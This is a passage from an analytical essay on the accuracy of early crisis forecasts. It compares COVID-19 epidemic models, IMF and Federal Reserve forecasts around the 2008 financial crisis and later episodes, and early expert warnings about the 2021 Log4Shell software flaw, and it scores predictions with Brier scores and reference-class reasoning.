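| Ashish Jha of Harvard, 10 June | 200,000 US deaths sometime in September | Passed on 22 September |

The Penn Wharton and government forecasts clearly failed, though they were made only weeks ahead. The Georgia figure is weaker evidence because the hospital wrote about lifting restrictions over the following month and did not clearly state that all the deaths would occur in that month. Jha's forecast turned out to be right. Ioannidis and colleagues had listed it because daily deaths fell below his figure of 800 to 1,000 soon afterwards, and they left the September outcome blank.

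Ioannidis and colleagues also count older forecasts as failures, but these examples are mixed too. In 2009, modellers predicted 3,100 to 65,000 British deaths from swine flu, and 457 people died. For mad cow disease, modellers predicted 50 to 150,000 human deaths, and by Ioannidis and colleagues' own account the toll was close to 50. That range contained the outcome but was too wide to be much use.

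Their list is also selective, because it includes only forecasts that were too high, or that they thought were. But in mid-March, when hospitals and governments were making their first big decisions, the modellers in McAndrew and Reich's panel underestimated US cases two weeks ahead by a factor of about seven. Ioannidis himself made a forecast that was too low, telling a journalist in early April that fewer than 40,000 Americans would die that season. He admits this in the paper, and blames it partly on missing data from nursing homes and partly on having "behaved like an expert".

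The critics' best evidence is the poor coverage of IHME's next-day prediction intervals. Exponential growth and changes in people's behaviour can't explain it, because almost nothing changes in a day. The critics also make a serious argument that the forecasts caused harm. New York, expecting to run out of beds, sent thousands of infected patients to nursing homes, where the virus could kill many more people. Elsewhere, hospitals postponed cancer treatment to make room for patients who never came. A forecast that is much too high can lead to deaths, although New York officials also chose a particularly dangerous way to free beds.

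Ioannidis and colleagues list more than a dozen causes of failure, including poor data, undisclosed methods, coding errors, teams without infectious-disease specialists, groupthink, and publicity that favours extreme forecasts. Funding and openness could fix some of these. They concede that exponential models will always be sensitive to small errors, and that modellers can only admit to more uncertainty. They also complain that models counted only COVID-19 deaths and ignored age, other diseases and the economy. These omissions are a good reason not to base a lockdown on a death forecast alone, but they do not make the forecast inaccurate.

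### Fat tails and precaution

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, argue that forecasters should not have produced single-number forecasts, even accurate ones, because epidemic death tolls are fat-tailed, meaning that rare, enormous values dominate the average. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected data on 72 epidemics since 429 BC that had each killed more than 1,000 people. The median toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. A forecaster could defend either figure as a single-number forecast for the next such epidemic, though they differ by a factor of 65. A government that prepared for either would be unprepared for the worst epidemics.

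Cirillo and Taleb fitted a curve to the death tolls of the largest epidemics. It implies that an epidemic known to kill at least a million people has about a 30% chance of killing at least ten million. The curve's tail is so fat that the average death toll would be infinite if the world's population did not limit it. Without that limit, the average of past death tolls would never converge, because a single new epidemic could outweigh all the others.

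Uncertainty about the growth rate raises the expected number of deaths, so a modeller who uses only the best estimate of growth will tend to understate it. If infections are equally likely to double every three days or every four, they multiply by an average of about 8,900 over six weeks, more than twice the result of assuming 3.5 days.

Taleb and colleagues also dismiss yes-or-no forecasts like those of the superforecasters. A forecast that gives a 3% chance of passing 200,000 cases gets the same score whether the outbreak then stops at 300,000 or 300 million, but those outcomes are very different for a government.

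Ioannidis and colleagues reply that serious modellers report a whole distribution and would never rely on a single number for a skewed quantity. This answers the objection in principle, but the ranges IHME reported were far too narrow. The statistician Andrew Gelman, commenting on both papers in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), wrote that "point forecasts are close to useless, and distributional forecasts are really hard".

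Critics make a stronger objection, that the 72 epidemics Taleb and colleagues analyzed are a badly biased sample. The list includes no epidemic from sub-Saharan Africa before HIV, and thousands of outbreaks that killed more than 1,000 people have probably left no record. Taleb and colleagues answer that the method deliberately studies extremes, and that random selections of 30 of the 72 give similar results. This defends the shape of the tail, because missing small outbreaks have little bearing on how the largest ones compare. But it doesn't help estimate whether a new outbreak will become one of the large ones. That probability depends on how many outbreaks stayed small, and resampling the same 72 can't account for outbreaks the list leaves out.

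The fit is also less certain than the language suggests. Only about 25 of the epidemics exceeded Cirillo and Taleb's threshold of 200,000 deaths. They estimated a tail parameter of 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. Any value above 1 implies an infinite average, but a true value slightly below 1, which implies a finite one, would be unsurprising.

Their claim that such quantities are "not forecastable" is also too broad. It applies to the size of an epidemic drawn at random from history, but not to next month's deaths in an epidemic already under way. Coroneo and colleagues found that some teams could forecast those deaths better than a simple curve.

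Taleb and colleagues argue that a passenger who doubts the pilot's skill should get off the plane without waiting for more evidence. Ioannidis and colleagues ask what the passenger should do if the plane is already in the air, which they think was New York's position in March. Both analogies depend on how burdensome it is to get off. Seat belts and masks are a small burden, but Ioannidis and colleagues compare a long lockdown to forbidding everyone to commute.

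Ioannidis and colleagues and Taleb and colleagues disagree less about measures than their tone suggests. Ioannidis and colleagues support masks and avoiding mass gatherings, and accept that an immediate lockdown made sense while tens of millions of deaths seemed possible. Taleb and colleagues, two of whom had urged early action in January 2020, favour masks, border controls and preventing superspreading events, and attribute lockdowns to the failure to do these early enough. The main disagreement is about what to do after the first weeks. Ioannidis and colleagues would relax expensive measures as the data improve, while Taleb and colleagues reply that more data do not make the tail thinner and that viruses mutate.

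Taleb's approach works best when the possible loss is total. If the disaster is survivable, its probability still matters when deciding on expensive measures, as it did in the argument over the superforecasters' 3% estimate. Ioannidis and colleagues make this point when they ask whether to prepare for an event with a 0.1% chance or a 0.001% chance, and at what price. Taleb and colleagues do not give a threshold.

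### Forecasts that undo themselves

Taleb and colleagues argue that nobody can judge a forecast by its accuracy once people have reacted to it. Their example is a warning on 30 June 2020 by Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known infectious-disease expert, that the country could reach 100,000 new cases a day. They read it as a signal of what could happen if nobody acted. The United States passed 100,000 daily cases in early November, so the warning did not prevent the outcome it described. It also had no deadline, so nobody could have scored it as a forecast.

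Imperial's March scenarios, the example that Record and Pershing chose, are a more plausible case. But British and American officials were also watching Italian hospitals fill up, and people change their behaviour without orders. Taleb and colleagues note that many people in Sweden stopped going to restaurants even without a lockdown. The projection therefore contributed to the lower death toll, but nobody can say how much.

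This uncertainty can shield a bad model from criticism, because its makers can always say that its predictions frightened people into acting. Ioannidis and colleagues describe this as the worst outcome of the debate, and warn that scientists may credit lockdowns with the entire gap between prediction and reality. They are right about the danger, but critics can make the opposite mistake of treating the entire gap as the model's error.

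Scoring forecasts over periods too short for a response to matter partly solves this problem. Most people who will die of COVID-19 in the next two weeks have already caught it, so reactions to a forecast can hardly change the number of deaths over that time. Such reactions can't explain the poor performance of IHME's next-day intervals. Short-term scoring does little to help evaluate the longer forecasts that governments most need when deciding whether to close schools. Coroneo and colleagues found that a simple curve did at least as well as the models over one week, where scoring is fairest. The models did better than the curve at three and four weeks, when people have had time to react.

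## Official and professional forecasts in financial crises

Economic forecasters in 2008 had decades of data, permanent staff and a fixed publishing schedule, all of which epidemic modellers lacked in early 2020. They also had plenty of warning, since banks had struggled to borrow from one another since August 2007, more than a year before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. But their forecasts in the weeks after Lehman failed were much too optimistic, and they took about six months to catch up. The early window, counted from Lehman's failure, closed on 10 November 2008.

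### What economists publish, and when

The most watched number is growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the yearly change in a country's output after inflation. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in trouble and monitors the world economy, publishes full forecasts each spring and autumn. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2007) was the first of the shorter updates it now posts in between. Private economists publish more often, and the monthly Blue Chip survey averages the forecasts of more than 50 of them.

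Central banks forecast mainly to decide interest rates. *Central Bank Macroeconomic Forecasting during the Global Financial Crisis* (Alessi, Ghysels and colleagues, 2014) describes how two of them forecast. The European Central Bank (ECB) publishes projections as ranges four times a year. Two of the four rounds involve the national central banks and take six to eight weeks, about as long as the whole early window, although staff keep revising their assumptions during the round. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, one of the regional banks in the US central banking system (the Fed), forecasts before each meeting of the committee that sets interest rates. Its staff start with a judgement about each part of spending, add up the parts, run the total through models of trade, jobs and prices, and repeat until the results look consistent.

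The New York staff call the result a modal forecast, meaning the single most likely path. They assume there is essentially no chance that events will follow it exactly, so they also estimate the risks around it.

All these forecasters work from old data. US statisticians publish their first estimate of a quarter's GDP about a month after the quarter ends, using partial surveys, and revise it for years as fuller records come in. When Lehman failed, the latest GDP figures covered April to June. In January 2009 the IMF estimated that US output had shrunk by 0.7% over the four quarters of 2008, but by late 2011 the official estimate was a 3.3% fall. Simon Potter of the New York Fed notes in a speech, *Models only get you so far* (Potter, 2019), that the committee that dates US recessions announced only in late November 2008 that one had begun in December 2007.

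### The IMF's forecast for 2009

In July 2008 the IMF (2008) expected the world economy to grow by 3.9% in 2009. It called the risks balanced and told policymakers that their top priority was inflation. AFP's *IMF says global economy in ‘tough spot’ despite higher growth* (2008) reported that the IMF had raised its forecast from 3.8% in April because the year had started better than expected.

| Date of forecast | World growth in 2009 | Change |
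|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2008 | 3.9% | +0.1 |
| 8 October 2008 | 3.0% | −0.9 |
| 6 November 2008 | 2.2% | −0.8 |
| 28 January 2009 | 0.5% | −1.7 |
| 19 March 2009 | −0.5% to −1% | −1.0 to −1.5 |
| 22 April 2009 | −1.3% | −0.3 to −0.8 |
| Outcome, as now measured | about 0% | |

Only the October and November forecasts were made early in the crisis, and both were far too high, though not unusual for the time. On 26 September, eleven days after Lehman failed, the IMF's former chief economist Michael Mussa predicted growth slightly below 3.5%. His paper, *Global Economic Prospects* (Mussa 2008), was subtitled "Surviving a Mild Case of Stagflation".

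The IMF's October forecast came out three weeks after Lehman's failure, but parts of it were older. The IMF (2008) assumed that exchange rates would stay at their average level from 18 August to 15 September, the day Lehman filed for bankruptcy. By November, oil had fallen so far that the IMF cut its assumed price for 2009 from $100 a barrel to $68. The IMF's *Rapidly Weakening Prospects Call for New Policy Stimulus* (2008) left out government spending that politicians were discussing but had not yet adopted.

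The IMF's *Global Economic Slump Challenges Policies* (January 2009) did include new government spending, worth 1.5% of GDP in the largest economies, yet its growth forecast for 2009 was 1.7 points lower than November's. The IMF's view of the underlying economy must therefore have worsened by more than 1.7 points.

The IMF predicted the timing of the recovery better than the depth of the recession. In October it expected a modest recovery to begin in the second half of 2009, and the US recession did end that summer.

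The IMF's last cuts to its 2009 growth forecast were too large. By March it expected the world economy to shrink by 0.5% to 1%, according to the German broadcaster DW (2009). The IMF's *Global Economy Contracts, With Slow Recovery Next Year* (2009) put the fall at 1.3%. The IMF's figure for actual growth was 0.03% as of October 2015, in DBnomics' *World* (2022), and −0.07% as of April 2020, in another DBnomics file. A chart in Our World in Data's *How fast is the global economy growing* (2026) still shows about zero. Some of the 1.3-point gap between forecast and outcome may come from later changes to the data and the IMF's country weights rather than forecast error. By the current figures, the January forecast was the closest.

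The choice of measure matters even more when scoring a forecast. The IMF weights countries by what their incomes can buy at home, which gives China and India heavy weight. At market exchange rates, its October forecast was 1.9% instead of 3.0%, and its January forecast was −0.6% instead of 0.5%.

### Why a run of cuts suggests slow updating

The economist William Nordhaus argued in *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987) that if a forecast is the average of all the outcomes the forecaster considers possible, nobody should be able to predict which way it will move next. If the IMF's staff had known in October that their November figure would probably be lower, they should have published the lower figure in October. If an outsider can predict a forecaster's next revision from the last few, the forecaster could have done better with the same information.

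The IMF cut its forecast five times in a row between July 2008 and April 2009. If each revision had been equally likely to go up or down, the chance of five straight cuts would have been 1 in 32. That figure overstates the evidence that the revisions were predictable, since people study this run because it ended in a severe recession. Much of the information behind the cuts was also new. In November, the IMF could not have known that output in the advanced economies was falling that quarter at an annual rate of 7½%.

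The IMF's own descriptions of the risks are better evidence. In October it saw "substantial downside risks" to its forecast, according to a second IMF article (2008). In November it called the upside risks limited, and in January it said that downside risks continued to dominate. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 75% chance of 3% growth and a 25% chance of none. The most likely outcome is 3%, but the average is 2.25%. If the forecaster publishes 3%, the next revision will on average be downwards by 0.75 points. The IMF's forecast was apparently closer to the most likely outcome than to the average, so by its own account the IMF should have expected to cut it.

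Publishing the most likely outcome is reasonable, but a finance ministry that budgets for it will be too optimistic on average whenever the risks are mostly on the downside. The IMF could have helped by attaching probabilities to the risks it described in words.

Longer records give firmer evidence of slow updating. In *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (2015), Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko compared changes in economists' average forecasts with the errors that remained afterwards. If the average took full account of the news, its latest change would not predict the remaining error. For US inflation, they found that each one-point rise in the average forecast was followed by an outcome about 1.2 points above the new forecast, so the economists had made less than half of the change that the news justified. Applied loosely to the IMF's October cut of 0.9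 points, this would have meant cutting another 1.1 points, to about 1.9%, which was closer to the outcome than the November forecast but still much too high.

The average forecast can be slow even when individual economists are not. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020), found that individual forecasters usually overreact to news, while the average of their forecasts underreacts. Each forecaster has seen different information, so when one makes a large change and others make none, the average moves too little. Slowness helped make McAndrew and Reich's pooled forecast safe by keeping cautious and alarmed members together, but it is a drawback when the news is bad for everyone.

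Slow forecast revisions also seem to be normal in recessions. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) examined forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Forecasters usually realised that a recession year would be different, but they missed its severity by a wide margin until the year was almost over. Official and private forecasts were nearly identical, so comparing them would not have revealed the error.

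### The New York Fed's review of its own forecasts

In *The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession*, a candid account from the New York Fed, Potter (2011) compares the bank's own staff forecasts with the outcomes.

In October 2007 the staff predicted that the US economy would grow by 2.6% over 2008. Based on forecasters' errors from 1986 to 2006, growth had a 70% chance of being between 1.3% and 3.9%. It was −3.3%, 5.9 points below the forecast. Potter points out that revisions account for part of this error, since the first official estimates were only mildly negative. The IMF's January 2009 figure of −0.7% would make the error 3.3 points, still two and a half times the usual margin of 1.3 points.

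Unemployment is a fairer test because statisticians hardly revise it. The staff's April 2008 forecast of the unemployment rate at the end of 2009 was 4.4 percentage points too low, equivalent to more than six million extra people out of work. Such a forecast should have been within 0.7 points of the outcome 70% of the time. If errors followed a normal distribution, one this large would be about six standard deviations, expected once in hundreds of millions of forecasts. Potter says that the assumption of a normal distribution is wrong. The usual margin came from two decades so calm that economists call them the Great Moderation, and it was never a good guide to how wrong a forecast could be in a banking crisis.

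Potter also checked how likely the staff had thought such a deep recession was, because a wide margin for error would have made the forecasts much more useful. To estimate this, the staff started with their central forecast, added a few alternative scenarios, such as a global credit crunch or a productivity boom, and gave each a probability, a typical duration and a typical severity. They then simulated many random paths for the economy and counted how many included a given fall in output. This is one way of turning scenarios into a forecast, as Runge and colleagues recommend for epidemics.

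The measure of depth was growth over the worst four consecutive quarters. It was −1.0% in the 1990–91 recession, −2.7% in 1981–82 and −10% in 1937–38. In the 2007–09 recession it was −5%, on the data available before a 2013 revision, so no other recession since the Second World War was a close match.

| Date of estimate | Chance of a recession | Chance of a fall of 5% or more | Brier score for the 5% fall | Log score |
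|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early August 2008 | 46% | under 3% | above 0.94 | below −3.5 |
| 20 November 2008 | 97% | about 15% | 0.72 | −1.9 |
| After Barro's correction | | about 50% | 0.25 | −0.7 |

The estimates moved both up and down. In April 2008 the staff put the chance of a recession at 80%, when one had already been under way for four months. By August, after some better data, they had cut the estimate to 46%. The IMF made its optimistic revision the same summer.

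By 20 November, ten days after the early window closed, the staff were almost certain of a recession but thought a fall of 5% or more unlikely. They underestimated how bad a recession after a banking collapse could be.

The New York Fed's staff were still ahead of most other forecasters. Alessi and colleagues compared the staff's estimates with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly US poll of economists. The two roughly agreed in October 2007, but a year later the surveyed economists were clearly more optimistic, and even the most pessimistic of them recognised the danger more slowly than the staff did.

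Potter gives three reasons for the failure. The staff had found no convincing evidence that houses were overpriced, though he thinks they should have acted on much weaker evidence. They paid little attention to new kinds of mortgage lending because they assumed that markets were efficient. They also underestimated how far trouble in the banks would spread to the rest of the economy and then back to the banks. He attributes all three to complacency after the long calm.

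Staff at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington did no better. AIER, a free-market research institute, found that their central forecast in September 2008 showed no recession, although the economy was in the tenth month of one. The forecast chart showed growth over four quarters, which can stay positive early in a recession, so AIER goes too far in reading it as 90% confidence that there would be no recession. The staff's December forecast was also too optimistic. It showed a major recession, followed by a rebound to growth of about 6% by 2013, when actual growth was 1.57%.

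### Barro's reference class

The staff improved their estimate by changing the set of past cases they compared the crisis with. After seeing a calculation like the ones above, Robert Barro, a Harvard economist on the New York Fed's advisory panel, observed that US share prices had fallen about as much, after inflation, as share prices in countries that went on to suffer depressions. When the staff took this into account, their estimate of the chance of a recession as deep as the one that occurred rose to about one half.

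In *What Are the Odds of a Depression?*, a newspaper article of 4 March, Barro (2009) used records for 34 countries, some going back to 1870. He defined a crash as a fall of at least 25% in inflation-adjusted share prices, and a depression as a fall of at least 10% in output or consumption per person. Of the 209 crashes outside major wars, 41 came with a depression, a base rate of 20%.

Barro's 20% and the New York Fed's 50% measure different things. Barro's number is the chance of a 10% fall per person, perhaps over several years, and the Fed's is the chance of a 5% fall over four quarters. The underlying research paper, *Stock-Market Crashes and Depressions* (Barro and Ursúa, 2009), used 30 countries and found a 22% chance of a depression after a crash without a war. The chance was 46% in cases that also involved a banking or currency crisis during worldwide distress, which were the closest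 match for late 2008. That 46% appears in the paper's abstract and is easy to confuse with the Fed's 50%.

| Reference class | Chance of a fall of 10% or more |
|---|---|
| All crashes, 34 countries | 28% |
| Crashes without a major war, 34 countries | 20% |
| Crashes without a war, 30 countries | 22% |
| Banking or currency crises in global distress, 30 countries | 46% |

The United States did not have a depression by Barro's definition, so his 20% has a Brier score of 0.04 and the 46% has one of 0.21. The New York Fed's 50% for a smaller fall has a score of 0.25, compared with 0.72 before the correction. All these scores come from one recession, so they can't show which class was best. The case for Barro's approach is that American data since 1945 contained no banking collapse, so a forecaster who relied on them could not learn the effects of one.

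On the day Barro's article appeared, The New Republic's *Sizing Up The Odds Of A Depression* objected that he had combined rich countries since the Second World War with everyone else. His article contains some support for this. Rich countries had been very stable since the war, and the worst case before 2008 was Finland's 13% fall in the early 1990s. The United States had gone through stock-market crashes of 49% in 1973–74 and 42% in 2000–02 with only mild recessions. But banking crises had been rare in those countries, and Finland's depression came with one, so it would have been a mistake to treat their stability as evidence about what happens when banks fail.

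Barro's correction is the clearest case in this record of people finding a better reference class in the middle of a crisis, but it probably came too late to be an early forecast. Potter gives no date for the staff's calculation, and he points readers to the article from March 2009, by which time the IMF had already cut its forecast to 0.5%. Share prices are available every day, and by the end of October 2008 the main US index had lost nearly 40% from its 2007 peak. Someone with Barro's historical data could therefore have applied the rule about six weeks after Lehman failed, long before GDP figures showed anything like a collapse.

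### What market prices could have added

Alessi and colleagues, who include economists from the ECB and the New York Fed, used the forecasts as staff made them at the time to test whether other market data could also have improved them. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) in year-ahead forecasts of GDP growth more than doubled during the crisis, from 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points at the ECB and from 1.8 to 4.0 at the New York Fed. Both banks overestimated growth on average. The ECB's year-ahead forecasts were hardly better than those it had made two years ahead.

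The New York Fed's typical error in forecasting inflation was 0.56 percentage points before the crisis and 0.55 during it, while the ECB's rose from 0.63 to 1.30. The ECB forecasts a measure that includes food and energy, whose prices swung wildly, so its larger errors do not mean that it was less skilful.

Daily market data, such as interest rates, commodity prices and share volatility, explained nearly half of the variation in the errors of the ECB's year-ahead growth forecasts, and 37% of the variation in the New York Fed's errors during the crisis. Past errors alone explained far less. An efficient forecast would already include the information in market data, so its errors would be unpredictable.

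These results show that the forecasters could have paid more attention to markets, but the benefit would have been smaller than the results suggest. The statistical models used the whole period up to 2012, including the crash itself, to identify which signals mattered. A forecaster in 2008 had no comparable crash in the recent data to learn from. The results also come from about a dozen years with one big recession, so the models may mostly describe that event.

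An inverted yield curve, the best-known market signal, has a longer record. The curve is inverted when governments pay less interest on long-term debt than on short-term debt, the reverse of the usual order, and in the United States a recession has usually followed. Potter, who by 2019 ran the New York Fed's markets group, recalled in his speech that staff spent much of 2006 and 2007 arguing about whether an inversion still meant what it used to. Meanwhile, the bank was asking people who worked in the markets how likely it was that a recession had already begun. Their estimates were rising in late 2007 but were still well below 50%, and the recession began that December.

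Prices also differ from probabilities because investors pay extra for assets that hold their value in a disaster, just as people pay more than the average loss for insurance. Suppose such an asset pays $100 if there is a recession and sells for $30. Buyers may believe the chance of a recession is only 20% and be paying the extra $10 for protection. Economists call the 30% implied by the price a risk-neutral probability, and forecasters have to adjust it before using it as a forecast.

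### Timing and depth

Some economists reply that nobody can forecast a crisis, because investors who saw one coming would sell at once and bring it forward. This objection is partly right about timing. In the comments under Potter's post, the economist David Andolfatto made a version of it, arguing that economists should be judged by their forecasts of what happens given certain conditions. Potter agreed that the exact date of a recession is hard to predict, but answered that very few economists at government agencies and large banks had predicted how deep a recession would be if one came.

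In November 2008 the New York staff put the chance of a recession at 97% but underestimated its depth. The IMF also underestimated the depth, though it got the timing of the recovery about right. Calling crises unforeseeable does not excuse these errors, because Barro's comparison suggests that forecasters could have given at least roughly sensible odds on the depth.

That claim is about what forecasters could do, and the evidence that they do it is weak. An, Jalles and Loungani found that economists usually miss the severity of recessions, including many with ordinary causes. The 50% estimate is also a single calculation, reported after the outcome was known, and Potter's review might not have included it if it had been wrong.

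Official bodies have since made more use of alternative scenarios. In early 2009 US regulators tested 19 large banks against a recession worse than most economists expected. Output fell by 3.3% that year in their adverse scenario, compared with 2% in the average forecast, and economists' own probabilities implied about a 15% chance of something at least that bad. Unemployment in 2009 averaged 9.3%, above the adverse scenario's 8.9%. In April 2026, soon after a war in the Middle East threatened oil shipments, the IMF (2026) forecast 3.1% growth for the year and published two scenarios for a longer or wider conflict. Three months later, the IMF's *Global Economy in Crosscurrents of War and Technology* (2026) lowered the forecast only to 3.0%.

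### Markets and forecasters in early 2020

The pandemic is a test of whether people had become quicker to react. US share prices set a record on 19 February 2020, four weeks after China closed off Wuhan and the day before Good Judgment's superforecasters gave their 3% forecast. Share prices then fell 34% in less than five weeks. Investors, like the superforecasters, had missed the growth in cases outside China, but they corrected their mistake much faster.

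Economists who forecast weekly data were slow to react, as McAndrew and Reich's panel was to cases that month. On 26 March the US government reported 3.28 million new claims for unemployment benefits in one week. News agencies' polls of economists had pointed to between 1 million and 1.7 million. The economists raised their forecasts for the following week to less than 4 million, but the figure was 6.6 million.

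The IMF did far better in 2020 than it had in 2008. In January 2020 it expected the world economy to grow by 3.3% that year. On 14 April, just under eight weeks after the market's peak, it cut this forecast by 6.3 points to −3.0%. The IMF (2025) now puts the outcome at −2.7%. In April it also forecast growth of 5.8% for 2021, and the outcome was 6.6%. In a box in *Global Economic Prospects* (2026), Kose, Lee and Sugawara of the World Bank call the recovery the strongest after any global recession since 1960.

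The IMF's task was probably easier in 2020. Governments had ordered shops, factories and airlines to close, so economists could estimate the loss by adding up the lost output of the closed industries. In 2008 they had to work out how mortgage losses would spread through banks to firms unconnected to housing. The accuracy of the April forecast was also partly luck. The IMF's June and October forecasts, of −4.9% and −4.4%, used more data but were less accurate.

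Share prices seem to have predicted the recovery better than economists did, but this is weak evidence that investors foresaw it. Prices reached their lowest point on 23 March and had regained all their losses by 18 August, while the IMF's forecasts were still too pessimistic. However, the Fed had promised on 23 March to buy bonds without limit, which raises share prices even if investors expect no more growth than before. The rebound would also have confused anyone using Barro's rule. The fall easily exceeded 25% in late March, but the index ended the year up 16%, so the crash would hardly show in annual historical data.

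### The recession that did not follow the 2023 bank failures

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, after customers tried to withdraw a large share of its deposits within a day or so. Signature Bank failed two days later. The Fed's staff presented new projections to its interest-rate committee on 21–22 March. According to the minutes, the staff now expected a mild recession to start later that year, with a recovery over the following two years. They also warned that recessions connected with financial trouble tend to be deeper and longer than others, as the Fed had learned from 2008.

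The predicted recession did not happen. The US economy grew by 2.5% to 3% in 2023, depending on the data release, and unemployment stayed below 4% all year. By July the staff had dropped the recession from their forecast.

The staff may have been close to forecasting a recession even before the bank failures. Late in 2022 they had judged a recession within a year almost as likely as not, because the Fed was raising interest rates quickly to reduce inflation. The Wall Street Journal's survey of economists put the chance of a recession within a year at 61% in both January and April 2023, so the failures between the two surveys had no visible effect on the average. No recession followed, which gives a 61% forecast a Brier score of 0.37. The yield curve, which had inverted in late 2022, also wrongly signalled a recession.

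When the staff projected a recession, they already knew that regulators had guaranteed all deposits at both banks and that the Fed had opened a new lending programme on 12 March. The government's rescue is therefore not a good excuse for their forecast.

A forecaster who learned from 2008 to compare any run on American banks with the worst banking crises would have been too pessimistic in 2023. Share prices gave a quick way to tell the two cases apart. The IMF reported that major share indices fell by about 25% in October 2008, whereas the main US index rose over March 2023.

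## Reviews of new kinds of cyber campaign

Economic forecasters can eventually check their forecasts against published GDP figures, but cyber forecasters often can't check theirs, because a company may not notice intruders in its network or may keep quiet about them. The hackers who broke into SolarWinds, an American software company, had access to its systems for about 14 months, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022).

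Early statements about cyberattacks also seldom come with a probability or a deadline, so the evidence consists mostly of reviews that officials and researchers wrote afterwards. These reviews can't be used to calculate a Brier score, and reviewers tend to pick the boldest predictions. For example, *How Putin's Cyberwar Failed in Ukraine* (Givens, Gorbachevsky and Biernat, 2023) tries to explain why analysts' "most extreme predictions" about Russian cyberattacks were wrong.

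### The first days of Log4Shell

Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to log events. In 2013 its volunteer developers accepted a feature that let text in a log message make the program contact another computer. An attacker who got a program to log the right line of text could make it run the attacker's code. In the video game Minecraft, pasting a short message into the chat box was enough.

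Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, became public on 9 December 2021, so the early window runs to about 3 February 2022. Thousands of other software packages included Log4j, and many organisations did not know where they were using it.

| Date in 2021 | Early statement | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December | Amit Yoran, head of the security company Tenable: the "most critical vulnerability of the last decade" | Not a forecast |
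| 13 December | Jen Easterly, director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA): sophisticated attackers will exploit it widely | Groups linked to Russia, Iran, China and North Korea used it within a year |
| Mid-December | Industry researchers: ransomware attacks will follow | One security company investigated several between January and March |
| 22 December | Agencies from five countries: exploitation is "likely to increase and continue over an extended period" | Attempts peaked that week and then fell, but did not stop |

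Yoran's remark comes from Bajak's *Discovery of major software vulnerability unleashes race to patch it* (2021), and Easterly's comes from CyberScoop's *CISA warns 'most serious' Log4j vulnerability likely to affect hundreds of millions*. CIO Dive reported the expectation of ransomware. The five-country forecast is in *Mitigating Log4Shell and Other Log4j-Related Vulnerabilities*, published by Australia's cyber agency (ASD's ACSC). The outcomes come from Cybersecurity Dive, the Cyber Safety Review Board and the security company Sophos.

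Taken literally, these forecasts did fairly well. Five days after Log4Shell was disclosed, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts a second to exploit it. CISA later listed it among the most routinely exploited flaws of 2021, although it was public for only three weeks of that year.

The clearest miss in the five-country forecast was its prediction of an "increase". The agencies called this "likely", which could mean 55% or 90%. If the increase did not happen, those probabilities have Brier scores of 0.30 and 0.81. Sophos, in *Log4Shell*, published on 24 January 2022, found that scans and attempted attacks peaked between 20 and 23 December. Even this miss is uncertain, though, because many of the December scans came from researchers checking for the flaw, and Sophos thought that a growing share of what it detected in January was real attacks.

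The alarm was mostly about how severe the flaw was. An executive at the security company CrowdStrike told Bajak that "the internet's on fire right now". *Widely used software with key vulnerability sends cyber defenders scrambling*, by Bing, Satter and Menn, reported that security executives expected widespread abuse. Neither statement includes an estimate of how many organisations would suffer serious harm, which is what governments and firms most needed to know.

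### The Cyber Safety Review Board's finding

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private-sector experts, reviewed the Log4Shell software flaw as its first case. In July 2022 it reported that attackers had exploited the flaw "at lower levels than many experts predicted", which it found somewhat surprising. It knew of no significant attack using the flaw on critical infrastructure, such as power or water systems. The Board gave no figure for what the experts had predicted, so the size of their error is unknown.

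The Board also doubted its data. It found no authoritative source on how often attackers had succeeded. Many organisations did not record whether intruders had used Log4j, and reporting was largely voluntary. Defenders often could not tell a criminal's scan from a researcher's. The Board heard from nearly 80 organisations and individuals in 90 days, but did not reach every sector. It accepted that organisations outside the United States may have had different experiences, but believed its findings applied to many of them too. Its chair told CBS News, in *Panel finds notorious Log4j internet bug did not lead to any "significant*, that the Board had "potentially limited visibility into exploitation" because no federal rule yet required infrastructure operators to report breaches.

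The finding is still evidence against there having been many serious breaches. If there had been ten, and the Board had an even chance of hearing about each, it would have missed all ten less than one time in a thousand, but it would have missed a single breach half the time. This calculation overstates the strength of the evidence because it treats those chances as independent, when victims with poor records would all tend to stay silent. However, the Board also examined classified information, and the US intelligence agencies told it that their own analysis did not contradict its account.

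The Board's finding is strongest for attacks that people would notice. The Board would almost certainly have known if hackers had shut down a city's water supply, but spying is much easier to miss. Thomas Pace, who heads a company that sells security products, argued in Industrial Cyber's *CSRB report not aware of any significant Log4j-based attacks on critical infrastructure* that undetected attacks may still have happened. His point is fair despite his commercial interest.

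One such case was in progress while the Board was working. According to CISA's *Iranian Government-Sponsored APT Actors Compromise Federal Network, Deploy Crypto Miner, Credential Harvester* (2022), hackers used Log4Shell to enter a US federal agency's network in February 2022. They installed software that mines cryptocurrency, stole passwords and took over the server that controls the network's accounts. CISA spotted suspicious traffic in April and investigated on site from mid-June to mid-July. The Board's report is dated 11 July, but CISA made the breach public only in November. The breach was hardly the catastrophe people had feared, but anyone scoring forecasts of government breaches in the summer of 2022 would have missed it.

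### Whether patching prevented the damage

When a dire warning is followed by less harm than expected, the warning may have been wrong or people may have acted on it, as with Imperial College's March 2020 projections. People certainly acted in this case. Security staff worked through weekends and the December holidays, and one US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, about 16 years of work for one full-time employee. Many organisations told the Board that the effort had delayed other important work, including fixing other flaws.

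At an assumed $100 an hour, that work cost $3.3 million. If a serious breach would have cost the department $50 million, the work had to reduce the chance of a breach by at least 6.6 percentage points to pay for itself. A forecast that the flaw was "critical" did not help the department make that calculation.

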